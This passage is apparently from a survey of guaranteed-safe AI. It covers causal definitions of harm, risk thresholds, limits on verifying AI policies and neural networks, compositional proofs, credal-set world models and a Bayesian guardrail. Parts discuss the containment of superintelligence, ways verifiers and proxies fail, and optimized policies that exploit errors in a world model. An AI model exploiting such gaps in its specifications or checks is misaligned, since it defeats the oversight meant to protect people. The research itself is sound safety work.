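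The default level separates harming someone from failing to help. If Batman keeps a set of golf clubs that he thought of giving to Robin, he harms Robin only if Robin had reason to expect them. A waiter who gets no tip has suffered harm in the United States but not in countries where nobody expects one. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, which appeared in an expanded version in 2026, measure the amount of harm as the largest value, over all the alternatives, of

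max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

If the customary tip is $20 but the diner has only $5, leaving $1 harms the waiter by $4.

Allowing any variable to be held fixed also produces false alarms. Richens and colleagues describe a soldier drowning in a river while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays put and the second sharpshooter fires. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, the soldier would have lived had the officer attempted a rescue. Under the definition, the officer therefore harmed the soldier, even though the officer could not have saved him. Beckers and colleagues also define "strict" harm, which excludes cases where the alternative would actually have been worse, but it does not exclude this case because the soldier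 dies either way.

The answer can also depend on which alternatives the modeller includes. In another of their examples, a self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car and steers into a fence, injuring its driver, Bob. If the only alternative in the model is the worse collision with the stationary car, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, and that he would have swerved to safety. If the model includes that option and Bob is right that he would have avoided the crash, the car strictly harmed him. A verifier would therefore need an agreed list of actions the agent could have taken.

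Beckers and colleagues proved that deciding whether an event caused harm is intractable in general. The running time probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. They expect practical models to be small enough that this won't matter. Richens and colleagues disagree, and point out that even their simple model of drug doses has a continuous range of actions and outcomes. The problem is worse for a verifier, which has to consider every history the model allows, not just one past event.

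### Is doing nothing the right baseline?

The two definitions give quite different figures for the same treatments:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | No treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who die | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Patients harmed, compared with no treatment (Richens and colleagues) | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Patients harmed, with recovery as the default (Beckers and colleagues) | 16% | 20% | 46% |

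The 16% are patients who die under Treatment 1 but would have recovered under Treatment 2. The 46% comes from extending the same method to untreated patients. Half of them die, and at least one of the treatments would have prevented 92% of those deaths.

Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. A rule that only minimized harm would then rank no treatment above Treatment 2, which saves many more people. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is an input that could be set to standard medical practice, and that harm is one consideration among others. They score each option by its ordinary benefit minus λ times its harm. If survival is worth 1, Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so Treatment 2 scores higher when λ is below 3.

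A simpler rule limits how much risk the agent adds:

P(catastrophe | the agent acts) − P(catastrophe | it does nothing) ≤ ε

A model checker can calculate both probabilities from an ordinary Markov decision process. But Richens and colleagues proved that the difference equals the expected harm minus the expected benefit, so an agent can make up for harm by preventing enough of it elsewhere. Treatment 2 passes easily because it lowers the risk of death by 30 percentage points. The rule is also weak when inaction is already dangerous. If humanity faced a 10% risk of catastrophe without the agent, a policy that removed that risk and created a new 10% risk would pass.

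Applying the limit to each person separately blocks some of these trades. Beckers and colleagues give the example of Billy, a healthy passer-by whose organs could save five patients. Killing him would reduce total deaths, but it would raise his risk of death from almost zero to certainty. The limit can't be zero, because nearly any useful action puts someone at slightly more risk. A limit of one in a million still allows five expected deaths among five million people.

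Recent papers have tried other baselines. *Owner-Harm* (2026) compares the situation of an AI agent's owner before and after the agent acts, and counts a loss as harm if one of the agent's actions helped cause it. If a flood was about to cost the owner $100,000 and the agent held the damage to $10,000, the agent could still be responsible for harm under this definition. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) still compares decisions with a default, but does so using the AI's own beliefs. It proves that observing an agent's behavior lets us bound how much harm the agent can expect its decisions to cause. This partly answers Dalrymple and colleagues, who considered requiring an AI never to give advice it believes to be harmful, but objected that nobody can reliably extract beliefs from an opaque model.

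A safety case, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe enough, can define harm without a baseline by counting losses. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents a safety case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. It defines unacceptable harm as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, over the lifetime of the products made with the agent. Harm from human malice must have a probability below 1 in 20,000. The safety case still has to consider causation when it adds up the probabilities, because each scenario must belong to exactly one branch. It assigns scenarios with several causes to the branch of the dominant cause, a rule it lists as untested on mixed cases.

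### Limits that an agent can fully meet

Dalrymple and colleagues hold that it must be possible to satisfy a specification completely, so that no pressure to optimize remains. An agent told to make a town's water as safe as possible can always do more, such as guarding the reservoir, then the roads leading to it, then the people who use those roads. An agent that only has to keep the water within set limits with probability 0.999 has nothing further to gain once its policy achieves this.

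For this reason they exclude measures that can rise without limit. A measure with a best possible value can cause the same problem if no policy can reach that value. Infiltration can't fall below zero, but since every real boundary leaks, an agent told to minimize it could keep building thicker walls around people forever. A threshold above the unavoidable leakage would let the agent stop.

Optimizing for the last bit of average benefit can cause most of the expected harm. Richens and colleagues fitted a model to trial data for the drug aripiprazole and found the dose with the largest average effect on symptoms. A somewhat lower dose reduced the expected harm by 90% and the average effect by only 2%.

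A related objection is that a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something like harm, may match people's judgment in ordinary situations but fail badly when a capable agent searches for unusual ways to score well on it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a specification may therefore need to be highly accurate. Learning the specification from human choices doesn't remove the difficulty, because even unlimited data of most kinds would fit several different sets of preferences.

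One proposal is to use conservative conditions, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. A proxy only correlates with safety, and the correlation can fail when a search reaches unusual policies. If a condition implies safety, no search can find an unsafe policy that meets it. However, a conservative condition also excludes some safe policies, possibly including all the useful ones. For example, an AI required to have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world could not run a waterworks.

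The reply is logically correct, but the implication has to hold for everything the agent could do. An 80-decibel limit is enough to protect ears from noise, but not from a drug that damages hearing. All the definitions above are precise enough to prove things about, at least in small models. A verifier can show that a policy meets one of them, but humans still have to judge whether meeting it is enough to keep people safe. They are more likely to judge correctly for a short list of physical limits than for a general definition of harm.

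### Whose preferences, and how much risk?

Definitions of harm use a measure of well-being, and different people have different ones. Dalrymple's bargaining procedure rejects any policy that leaves room for a gain to one stakeholder at no cost to the others, but several candidates usually remain. Suppose a town and the farmers upstream share a river and are considering three policies:

| Policy | Gain to the town | Gain to the farmers | Product |
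|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 16 |

No policy here is better than another for both sides. The best-known way to choose, due to the mathematician John Nash, is to pick the policy with the largest product of the two sides' gains over what each would have without an agreement, which here is B. But if the farmers could secure 4 of these units on their own, their gains would shrink to 1 under B and 4 under C. Policy A would leave them worse off than no agreement, and C would be chosen because its product would be 8, compared with 6 for B. The choice of baseline thus affects which policy is chosen in bargaining as well as the definition of harm.

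Critch thinks boundaries could have a special role in such negotiations. Parties with little else in common can check whether someone has crossed a boundary, so he expects them to agree on respecting boundaries more easily than on most other preferences. He presents this as a hypothesis and suspects there is a theorem to prove.

Adding up harm across people raises a question of fairness. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each harm 1,000 people out of 100,000. One policy chooses them at random, and the other takes them all from one poor minority. The totals are equal, but most people would judge the policies very differently. Beckers and colleagues propose a penalty whenever the average harm to some group exceeds the average for the whole population by a set amount, which requires someone to list the groups in advance.

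Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society could set the level of acceptable risk with a risk curve, which limits the yearly frequency of accidents of each size. People's choices are an uncertain guide to where the curve should lie. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, driving at 80% of the speed limit cuts the chance of a fatal accident from one in a million to one in two million, and most people still prefer to drive at the limit. Yet after the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and more of them died as a result. A regulator who copied these attitudes would be more lenient about familiar dangers than about frightening new ones, whatever the actual probabilities.

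### A clause for a water supply

Suppose a town of 10,000 households wants an AI system to run its waterworks, and the residents' wish is "keep the clean water coming". Engineers first choose what to measure: the water available to each household each day, and the concentration of certain contaminants at the tap. They call a day *bad* if more than 100 households get less than 50 liters per person, or get water with a listed contaminant above its limit. The clause is then

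P≤0.001 [ F≤30 bad ]

This means the probability of a bad day within 30 days is at most one in a thousand. An AI system could draft the clause, but the residents would still have to choose the numbers.

The clause lets 100 households go without water every day, even if they are always the same 100 in the poorest part of town. The engineers could write a separate clause for each household, with the same probability limit. That protects every district, though it still allows an average of ten households to have a bad day during the month.

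A policy could also save money by replacing chlorine with a poisonous chemical that is not on the list. Or it could pump the groundwater dry by day 30, since the clause doesn't cover day 31. The engineers could prevent the first problem by allowing only approved chemicals, though this condition is conservative and would exclude some safe new ones. They can fix the second by setting a minimum for the groundwater left at the end.

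The possibility of drought makes the choice of baseline matter again. Suppose there is a 0.01 probability of a drought so severe that no operator could supply the town. Then no policy can meet the limit of 0.001, and the verifier must reject them all. The engineers might instead require the AI to add no more than 0.001 to the existing risk. If they define that risk as what would happen if the AI did nothing and the pumps stood unattended, the town is certain to run dry, so every policy passes, including one that poisons the water. If they compare the AI with the present human operators, whose risk is 0.01, the limit becomes 0.011 and the clause is useful again.

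The clause also leaves out taste, the fish in the river and the price of water. Residents might put up with bad-tasting water for a month, and the preferences are coarse because they omit such things. Omitting price is more serious, because water counts as available under the clause even if a household can't afford it.

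## Theorems on what can be checked

Once the residents agree on a clause for their water supply, someone has to check whether the AI system's policy meets it. Some theorems about such checks show that certain verifiers cannot exist, and others show how fast the resources needed for verification grow.

### No verifier works for every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. Someone could write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H outputs. If H outputs "stops", D loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops, so H is wrong about D either way. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case.

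Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Suppose a program G has the property and a program that runs forever without output lacks it. (If the program that runs forever has it, the same argument works for the opposite property.) To find out whether a program T stops on an input I, one can write a new program that runs T on I and then behaves like G. The new program has the property exactly when T stops on I. Anyone who could always decide the property could therefore solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

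Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this argument to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021). Their program HaltHarm runs a program T on an input I and then runs a routine that harms humans. HaltHarm does harm exactly when T stops, so no program can decide, for every program and input, whether running it will harm anyone. They assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and conclude that nobody can compute when to stop such a machine.

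### Proving things about one program

The theorem allows a verifier that sometimes answers "not proved". Such a verifier could reject HaltHarm because it contains a harmful routine, without determining whether T stops. It would also reject harmless versions of HaltHarm, in which T runs forever. By Rice's theorem, every sound verifier that always gives an answer must reject some safe programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues compare their problem to finding "busy beavers", which is also undecidable in general. Busy beavers are the Turing machines (simple model computers) of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. When they wrote, about 40 five-state machines were still unsettled. In 2024 a group of mostly amateur researchers settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. Undecidability means that no single method will work for every size, but it did not prevent a proof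 for five states. One six-state machine known by 2016 runs for more than 10^36,534 steps.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept the theorem but point out that it is about *arbitrary* programs. They recommend building AI systems that are certain to stop. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic on an input of fixed length, so a verifier could in principle try every input. There are 2^L possible inputs of L bits. If the input is two 32-bit sensor readings, or 64 bits, trying them all at a billion checks per second would take 585 years.

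A less demanding option is a filter that judges each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. This requires a formal test of what is acceptable, and an agent can still do harm through a series of outputs that are acceptable one by one. Running a network in a loop, as agents do, also removes the guarantee that the system stops. Melo and colleagues propose restoring that guarantee with a step counter. They say this makes verification possible in principle but doesn't make the system safe or the check practical. They suggest keeping the number of cases near 2^80 rather than 2^1,000,000, but even 2^80 checks would take 38 million years at the rate above.

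Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that restricted programs would help against epidemics, poverty or climate change. Dalrymple's design partly avoids this objection, because only the policy, not the AI that finds it, has to be simple enough for a proof. We can't determine from computability theory whether such a policy would be capable enough.

### State explosion

Finite Markov decision processes are much easier. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* describes the tools for checking them as mature. To bound the probability of catastrophe under every possible policy, a verifier can give each state *s* a number *x(s)*, with 1 for catastrophe itself, and require for every action *a* that

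x(s) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × x(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states *s′*. The smallest non-negative numbers that satisfy all these inequalities are the worst-case probabilities. Linear programming finds them in time polynomial in the size of the model. Roughly, this means that doubling the number of states multiplies the time by at most a fixed factor.

But people describe systems with variables, and each additional on-off variable doubles the number of states:

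| On-off variables | States | Memory for one 8-byte number per state |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 8.2 kilobytes |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 8.4 megabytes |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 8.6 gigabytes |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 8.8 terabytes |
| 60 | 1.15 × 10^18 | 9.2 exabytes |

This is the state explosion problem. The town in the water clause has 10,000 households, and recording only whether each one has water gives about 10^3,010 states.

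Better storage helps a little. *Explicit Model Checking of Very Large MDP using Partitioning and Secondary Storage* (2015) divides the model into pieces and keeps them on disk, but a disk a thousand times larger than the computer's memory makes room for only ten more variables. Decision diagrams save space by storing repeated structure once. According to *Symblicit Exploration and Elimination for Probabilistic Model Checking* (2020), these diagrams have had some success with probabilistic models, but they are harder to keep compact because such models contain many different numbers.

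### When the agent can't see the state

The calculation above assumes that the policy can see the true state. Real controllers have sensors that reveal only part of it, which is usually modeled as a partially observable Markov decision process. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that if the agent has only probabilistic information about the state and there is no fixed time limit, it is undecidable whether some policy succeeds with probability above a given threshold.

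This is hard because the best action can depend on the agent's belief (the probability it gives to each state), and even a tiny model allows infinitely many beliefs. Suppose the operators of the three-state plant can see a catastrophe but can't tell Strained from Normal. While the plant keeps running, the probability that it is Strained goes from 0 to 0.1, then 0.0941, then 0.0944, and never returns to an earlier value.

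Checking a given policy is still possible if its memory is finite. A policy with 1,000 memory states and a plant with three states together make a Markov chain with at most 3,000 states. Dalrymple's plan needs only this kind of check, since training can search for a policy without a guarantee of finding one. But if training finds no acceptable policy, people may never learn whether one exists.

*Complexity of Conditional Planning under Partial Observability and Infinite Executions* (Rintanen, 2012) avoids the undecidability by leaving out probabilities and looking for plans that always keep the system within a set of desired states. This rules out plans that accept a small risk, as most useful policies must.

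### Neural networks

Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that output max(0, *x*). If we fix which ReLUs are on (passing their input through) and which are off (outputting zero), the network becomes a linear formula, and a verifier can handle it with linear programming. But *n* ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations. The prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) had 300 ReLUs each, so each network had up to about 2 × 10^90 combinations.

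Katz and colleagues proved that finding out whether any input violates a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm by running the network on the input, but nobody has a polynomial-time method for finding one in every case, and most computer scientists believe there is none. The proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle asks whether some setting of on-off variables meets a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three things to be true. A single ReLU can test a condition:

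1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

This is 1 if any of the three inputs is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The results for *n* conditions add up to *n* only if the setting meets them all. A fast verifier for networks could therefore solve the puzzle quickly. Katz and colleagues still proved several properties of the collision-avoidance networks, because their method could ignore many of the ReLUs.

Making the network narrower does not make verification much easier. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) show that verification takes polynomial time with one neuron per layer but is NP-complete with four. The cases of two and three are open. Their hardness proof packs all the true-false variables into the digits of one base-4 number, with 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, "true, false, true" becomes 0.131 in base 4, which is 29/64.

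They also show that proving that *every* input meets a specification is coNP-complete. This weakens the hope that an AI could find a proof that people could then easily check. The checker has to read the whole proof, and unless NP equals coNP, which few experts expect, some safe networks have no proof of reasonable length for an AI to find.

A controller applies its network repeatedly. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) studied whether a network with four neurons per layer, whose output becomes its next input, can ever reach a given region. With a limit on the number of steps, the problem is NP-complete if we measure running time against the limit itself. If we measure it against the number of digits in the limit (seven for a million steps), the problem is NEXP-complete, so it provably has no polynomial-time method. With no limit, the problem is undecidable.

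The undecidability proof stores the memory of a Turing machine in the digits of the network's numbers, which requires exact arithmetic. Each shift of the memory multiplies a number, and any rounding error in it, by four. An ordinary 32-bit number holds about twelve such digits, so a real controller couldn't run this construction for long. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm add that such worst cases don't explain how verifiers perform on trained networks. They expect networks that never amplify differences between inputs to be easier to verify.

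State space models, an alternative to the transformers behind most language models, have similar limits. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) proves that no algorithm can always determine whether some input makes such a model behave in a given way. It reports similar results for one kind of transformer.

### What a deadline buys

A deadline makes both the planning problem and the repeated-network problem decidable. For a known policy in a finite model, the check takes a modest amount of computation, because each step requires one more pass over the states. A one-week deadline requires 168 passes if the policy acts once an hour and 604,800 if it acts once a second.

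Finding the best policy for an agent with limited sensors still takes a lot of computation. An agent that makes ten decisions, with two available actions and two possible observations between decisions, can face 1,023 observation histories. A policy picks an action for each, so there are 2^1,023 policies, or about 10^308. Good algorithms avoid trying them all, but the computation can still grow very quickly with the number of steps. The guarantee also ends at the deadline, so the water clause needed a minimum for the groundwater.

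### What a coarser model buys

Abstraction replaces a detailed model with a smaller one that leaves out some distinctions. If the town's 10,000 households are interchangeable in the model, the verifier can track only the number that lack water. This reduces 10^3,010 states to 10,001 with no loss of accuracy for the original clause. But the smaller model doesn't record which households lack water, so the verifier can't use it to check whether they are always the same ones.

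When the merged states behave differently, the verifier has to assume the worst case. Suppose it merges Normal and Strained in the three-state plant into one state, Running. The chance of catastrophe from Running is then between 0 and 0.01 per step, so the upper bound over three steps is 1 − 0.99³, or about 0.03. That is about six times the limit of 0.005, so the verifier can't approve the original policy, even though the policy meets the limit.

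Network verifiers involve a similar tradeoff. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) distinguishes complete verifiers, which take exponential time in the worst case, from incomplete ones, which run in polynomial time but leave some true properties unproved. For example, a network that computes max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*) for *x* between −1 and 1 never outputs more than 1, because only one of the two terms can be positive at a time. An incomplete verifier that bounds each term separately gets an upper bound of 2, so it could prove that the output never exceeds 2.5 but not that it never exceeds 1.5.

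### Splitting a system into parts

A system with 30 on-off variables might consist of three parts with ten variables each. Checking the parts separately involves 3,072 states (3 × 1,024) instead of 1.07 billion, although the verifier must consider each state with every input the part might receive. Few parts are safe regardless of what the others do, so each needs an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. Amir Pnueli introduced this method, called assume-guarantee reasoning, in 1985.

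Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, give a general rule for it, in work that ARIA funded. For each part, the verifier checks two things:

- If the part is in a safe state and its inputs meet the assumption, its next state is also safe.
- If the part is in a safe state, its outputs meet the guarantee.

It then checks that the guarantees of all the parts, together with the whole system's assumptions about its surroundings, imply each part's assumption. If so, a system that starts safe stays safe.

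The parts may depend on each other. The proof for a water treatment plant can assume steady power from a generator, while the proof for the generator assumes steady cooling water from the plant. This is not circular, because each proof uses its assumption about the present step only to draw a conclusion about the next one.

Finding suitable assumptions can be difficult. If the works guarantees 90 cubic meters an hour and the proof for the pumps assumes 100, the check fails even if the pumps would run well on 80. Risks also add up. To keep the total risk for ten parts below 0.001, engineers might have to keep the risk for each part below 0.0001. The rule covers only the connections in the model, so a flood that hits the works and the generator together must be modeled as an input to both.

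Assume-guarantee reasoning suits the narrow agents in Dalrymple's plan. The proof about the top-level policy can assume that each agent will meet a stated contract, and the verifier can check each agent against its contract once the agent exists.

Capucci and Myers also extend their rule to systems that change continuously, using Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function gives each state a number that is zero at the desired state and falls as the system returns to it. Suppose a tank's water level is *x* meters from its target and changes at the rate *a* − *x*, where *a* is a disturbance. The function V = *x*² changes at a rate of at most *a*² − V. If *a* stays between −0.5 and 0.5, a level that starts within 0.5 meters of the target stays within that range. Supermartingale certificates are similar to Lyapunov functions but apply to systems with randomness.

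Now add a second tank, whose level is *y* meters from its target and changes at the rate *x* − *y*. The function W = *y*² changes at a rate of at most V − W. The obvious function for the pair is V + W, but the two V terms cancel, which leaves a bound of *a*² − W. That bound doesn't force the sum to fall when V is large and W is small. Capucci and Myers require "enough slack" to prevent this. Counting the first tank twice provides it, since 2V + W changes at a rate of at most

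2a² − V − W ≤ 2a² − ½(2V + W)

This keeps the second tank within 1 meter of its target if both tanks start close enough to their targets. Analyzing the tanks one after the other gives a tighter limit of 0.5 meters, so the combined certificate loses some precision. Capucci and Myers have worked out the algebra for such combinations but leave practical tools to future work.

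## Guarantees when the model of the world may be wrong

The proofs so far assume the numbers in the model are correct. If engineers know only that a Strained plant fails with a probability between 0.01 and 0.03 per step, they can put the whole range into the model and look for a proof that covers every value in it.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

Suppose any extra probability of failure comes out of the chance of returning to Normal. A Strained plant then has these probabilities, which must still add up to 1:

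| To Normal | To Strained | To Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 to 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 to 0.03 |

Computer scientists call a model with such ranges an interval Markov decision process. A robust Markov decision process is more general and allows any set of possible transition probabilities. The agent looks for a policy that does well under the least favorable probabilities in the set, as Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*.

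To check a policy, the verifier works backward from the deadline. In each state it uses the values that make catastrophe most likely:

| Steps left | Worst case from Normal | Worst case from Strained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.0312 |
| 3 | 0.00582 | not needed |

The last figure is 0.9 × 0.003 + 0.1 × 0.0312. The policy met the limit of 0.005 when the failure probability was exactly 0.01, but now exceeds it.

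Someone who considered every value between 0.01 and 0.03 equally likely could use their average, 0.02. This gives a 0.00388 probability of catastrophe, so the policy would pass. But the engineers may have no grounds for thinking the values equally likely. Their uncertainty is then Knightian, and they can represent it with a credal set, which *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) defines as a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means the set contains every mixture of its members, and "closed" means it includes its boundary. The philosopher Isaac Levi named credal sets, and Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around them, according to *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026).

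For a credal set K and a loss *f*, the worst-case expectation is

max over P in K of E_P[ f ]

If *f* is 1 in a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, this is the worst-case probability of catastrophe. For a reward, the worst case is the minimum expectation. The expectation of a mixture lies between the expectations of its parts, so the worst case is at a corner of the set. The credal set for the Strained plant is a line segment, so the verifier needs to check only its two ends.

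The backward calculation lets the unknown probability change from one step to the next. This makes no difference for the plant, where 0.03 is always the worst value, but it can loosen the bound elsewhere. Suppose a coin lands heads with a fixed but unknown probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Two tosses give different results with probability at most 0.5. If the coin's bias could change depending on the first result, that probability could reach 0.6, so 0.6 is a sound but overly pessimistic bound for the fixed coin.

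### How wide should the set be?

The engineers could also consider a gentler policy, which halves the chance that a Normal plant becomes Strained, from 0.1 to 0.05, at the cost of some output. The worst-case probability of catastrophe within three steps depends on the top of the range they put in the model:

| Highest failure probability in the set | Original policy | Gentler policy |
|---|---|---|
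| 0.02 | 0.0039 | 0.0020 |
| 0.03 | 0.0058 | 0.0030 |
| 0.06 | 0.0116 | 0.0060 |

Suppose the true value is 0.03. If the engineers stop the range at 0.02, the verifier approves the original policy even though it breaks the limit. If they extend the range to 0.06, the verifier rejects both policies, and the plant has to stay off even though the gentler policy is safe. The range must be wide enough to avoid false guarantees but narrow enough that some useful policy passes. The engineers need evidence about the plant to decide where the range should end, because they can't calculate this from the model alone.

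The commenter who restated davidad's plan as a theorem about strawberries told him that if the idea is right, there should be a minimal toy example of a set between these extremes. Davidad reportedly agreed and had such a demonstration on his list. The plant is such an example in a weak sense, because the range up to 0.03 excludes a dangerous policy and keeps a useful one. But it has only one unknown number, and a model of the world would have a great many.

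The discount that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for errors in the model, (1 − ε)ⁿ, corresponds to a credal set. At each step, the model is right with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε anything may happen, including immediate catastrophe. Even with ε = 0.0001, the bound over 1,000 steps is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905, which allows up to about a 9.5% chance of violating the specification. To keep that chance below 0.5% over the same number of steps, ε would have to be about 0.000005.

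The bound applies whatever the model's errors are, but the error rate ε has to hold in the situations that the policy brings about. If engineers estimate ε from ordinary operation, the error rate under the chosen policy could be much higher than their estimate, because the search for a high-scoring policy favors policies that exploit mistakes in the model.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Dalrymple's original proposal specifies an "infra-Bayesian" world model. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (who posts as Diffractor), presents this theory, which addresses agents whose hypotheses don't include the truth. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis and revises it as evidence arrives. The strongest guarantees for such agents assume that one hypothesis is exactly right. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy argued that an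 agent that is part of the world it models can't have an exactly right hypothesis, because the agent has to compute with all its hypotheses and is therefore too complex to fit inside any one of them.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be incomplete. For example, it might specify the chance of rain but leave the neighbors' behavior unspecified. The agent evaluates each hypothesis by the worst case it allows, but can assign ordinary probabilities to different hypotheses.

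Worst-case reasoning can make an agent abandon a good plan when it learns something midway. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A ball is drawn, and the agent must guess red or black. It wins if the guess is correct or the ball is yellow. Planning to guess black wins with probability 2/3 whatever the proportions, while planning to guess red could win with probability as low as 1/3, so the agent plans to guess black. Before guessing, it learns that the ball is not yellow. The urn might contain no black balls, so the worst-case probability of winning is now 0 for black and still 1/3 for red. The agent therefore switches to red, even though planning to guess black had the better worst case at the start.

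Infra-Bayesianism prevents this by remembering what the agent would have won in the cases that the observation ruled out. It evaluates a reward *f* as

λ E_μ[ f ] + b

where μ is a probability distribution, λ is its weight, and the offset *b* records that remembered value. An urn with no black balls has 60 yellow ones, which would have won the agent a great deal. With the offset included, that urn is no longer the worst case for black, and the agent keeps to its plan.

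A verifier that checks a fixed policy makes no such updates, so it can use plain credal sets. Dalrymple says in a footnote that these are mostly what he means by "infra-Bayesian". They combine chance with unknown choices in a mathematically natural way, and existing model-checking algorithms can build on them. He leaves out infra-Bayesian physicalism, a more ambitious theory of agents inside the world, because he expects policies based on it to fail conservative safety requirements.

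Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian learning agent. They tested it on a "trap bandit", a choice between two arms that pay 1 with probability 0.3 and 0.7. In a risky world, the arm with the higher payoff also sometimes costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent treats the safe and risky worlds as a Knightian uncertainty and learns the payoffs in the ordinary way. The comparison is with greedy Bayesian agents, which always take the action with the highest expected reward:

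| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Regret is the expected reward lost compared with the best policy for the true world. Caution protects the agent against a badly wrong estimate of the risk. But the cautious agent does no better than a Bayesian whose estimate is right, and when nearly all worlds are safe, its median regret is about a hundred times that Bayesian's. The implementation handles only small problems in which actions don't change the state, so it is a long way from planning inside a world model.

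### Models that support proofs

A credal set can also cover detail that a model leaves out. Suppose a Strained plant's failure probability rises from 0.01 when a bearing is cool to 0.03 when it is hot. Engineers can leave the temperature out of the model and keep the range of probabilities. This abstraction is sound as long as the real plant never does anything that the smaller model rules out.

Let *h* map each detailed state *x* to a coarse state, and let the coarse model give each coarse state a set of possible distributions over the next one. The abstraction is sound if, for every *x*, the true distribution of *h*(next state) belongs to the set for *h*(*x*). Then the worst case in the coarse model is at least as bad as the system's true behavior. If the bearing can get hot enough to raise the failure probability to 0.05, the range up to 0.03 is unsound, and so is every guarantee based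 on it. Dalrymple and colleagues give a more general definition, in which a detailed state may correspond to several coarse ones.

Nora Ammann stresses in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model might establish only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. That bound can be true, and enough for a safety proof, even if nobody can predict the exact temperature.

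In a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple said people should be able to use a world model to prove, for example, that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1%. He described the model as "not a simulator", since nobody can forecast the weather 15 years ahead. He expects the proofs to be far too complicated for people to follow, but the assumptions behind them would be scientific theories that the human scientific community could just about understand.

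Neural networks could help with the proofs even though people can't read them, because a network's output can be checked without trusting the network. For example, suppose the level *x* of a tank falls at a rate equal to *x*, and a network proposes a curve *y* for the level over time, starting from the right value. A checker can measure how far the rate of change of *y* is from −*y*. If the difference is never more than δ, the true level is always within δ of the curve.

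This works less well when small differences grow. If the level rises at a rate equal to *x*, the error after ten units of time can be as large as 22,000δ. Ammann therefore recommends the approach for areas with solid science and little chaos. In a chaotic system such as the weather, it may be possible to prove something about how often an event happens even when the event can't be forecast.

The evidence that AI can produce suitable models is weaker than the evidence that it can help with proofs. Ammann's examples include WorldCoder, an early system in which a language model writes a model of its environment as a program, and Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned entirely in a simulation fitted to data. The rubber on the bat was the hardest part to simulate, and an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. But the approximation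 could not support a safety proof, because it has no certified error bound. A sound abstraction has to cover every shot, and winning shows only that the model is useful on typical ones. In his 2026 interview, Dalrymple said that the programme's own work on world modelling was still theory, with no tools that people could try.

### A cautious Bayesian

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, start with many possible models, which they call theories, and use data to narrow them down. Before each action, a guardrail calculates the probability of harm under every theory that is still plausible, and blocks the action if the highest of these probabilities is above a threshold.

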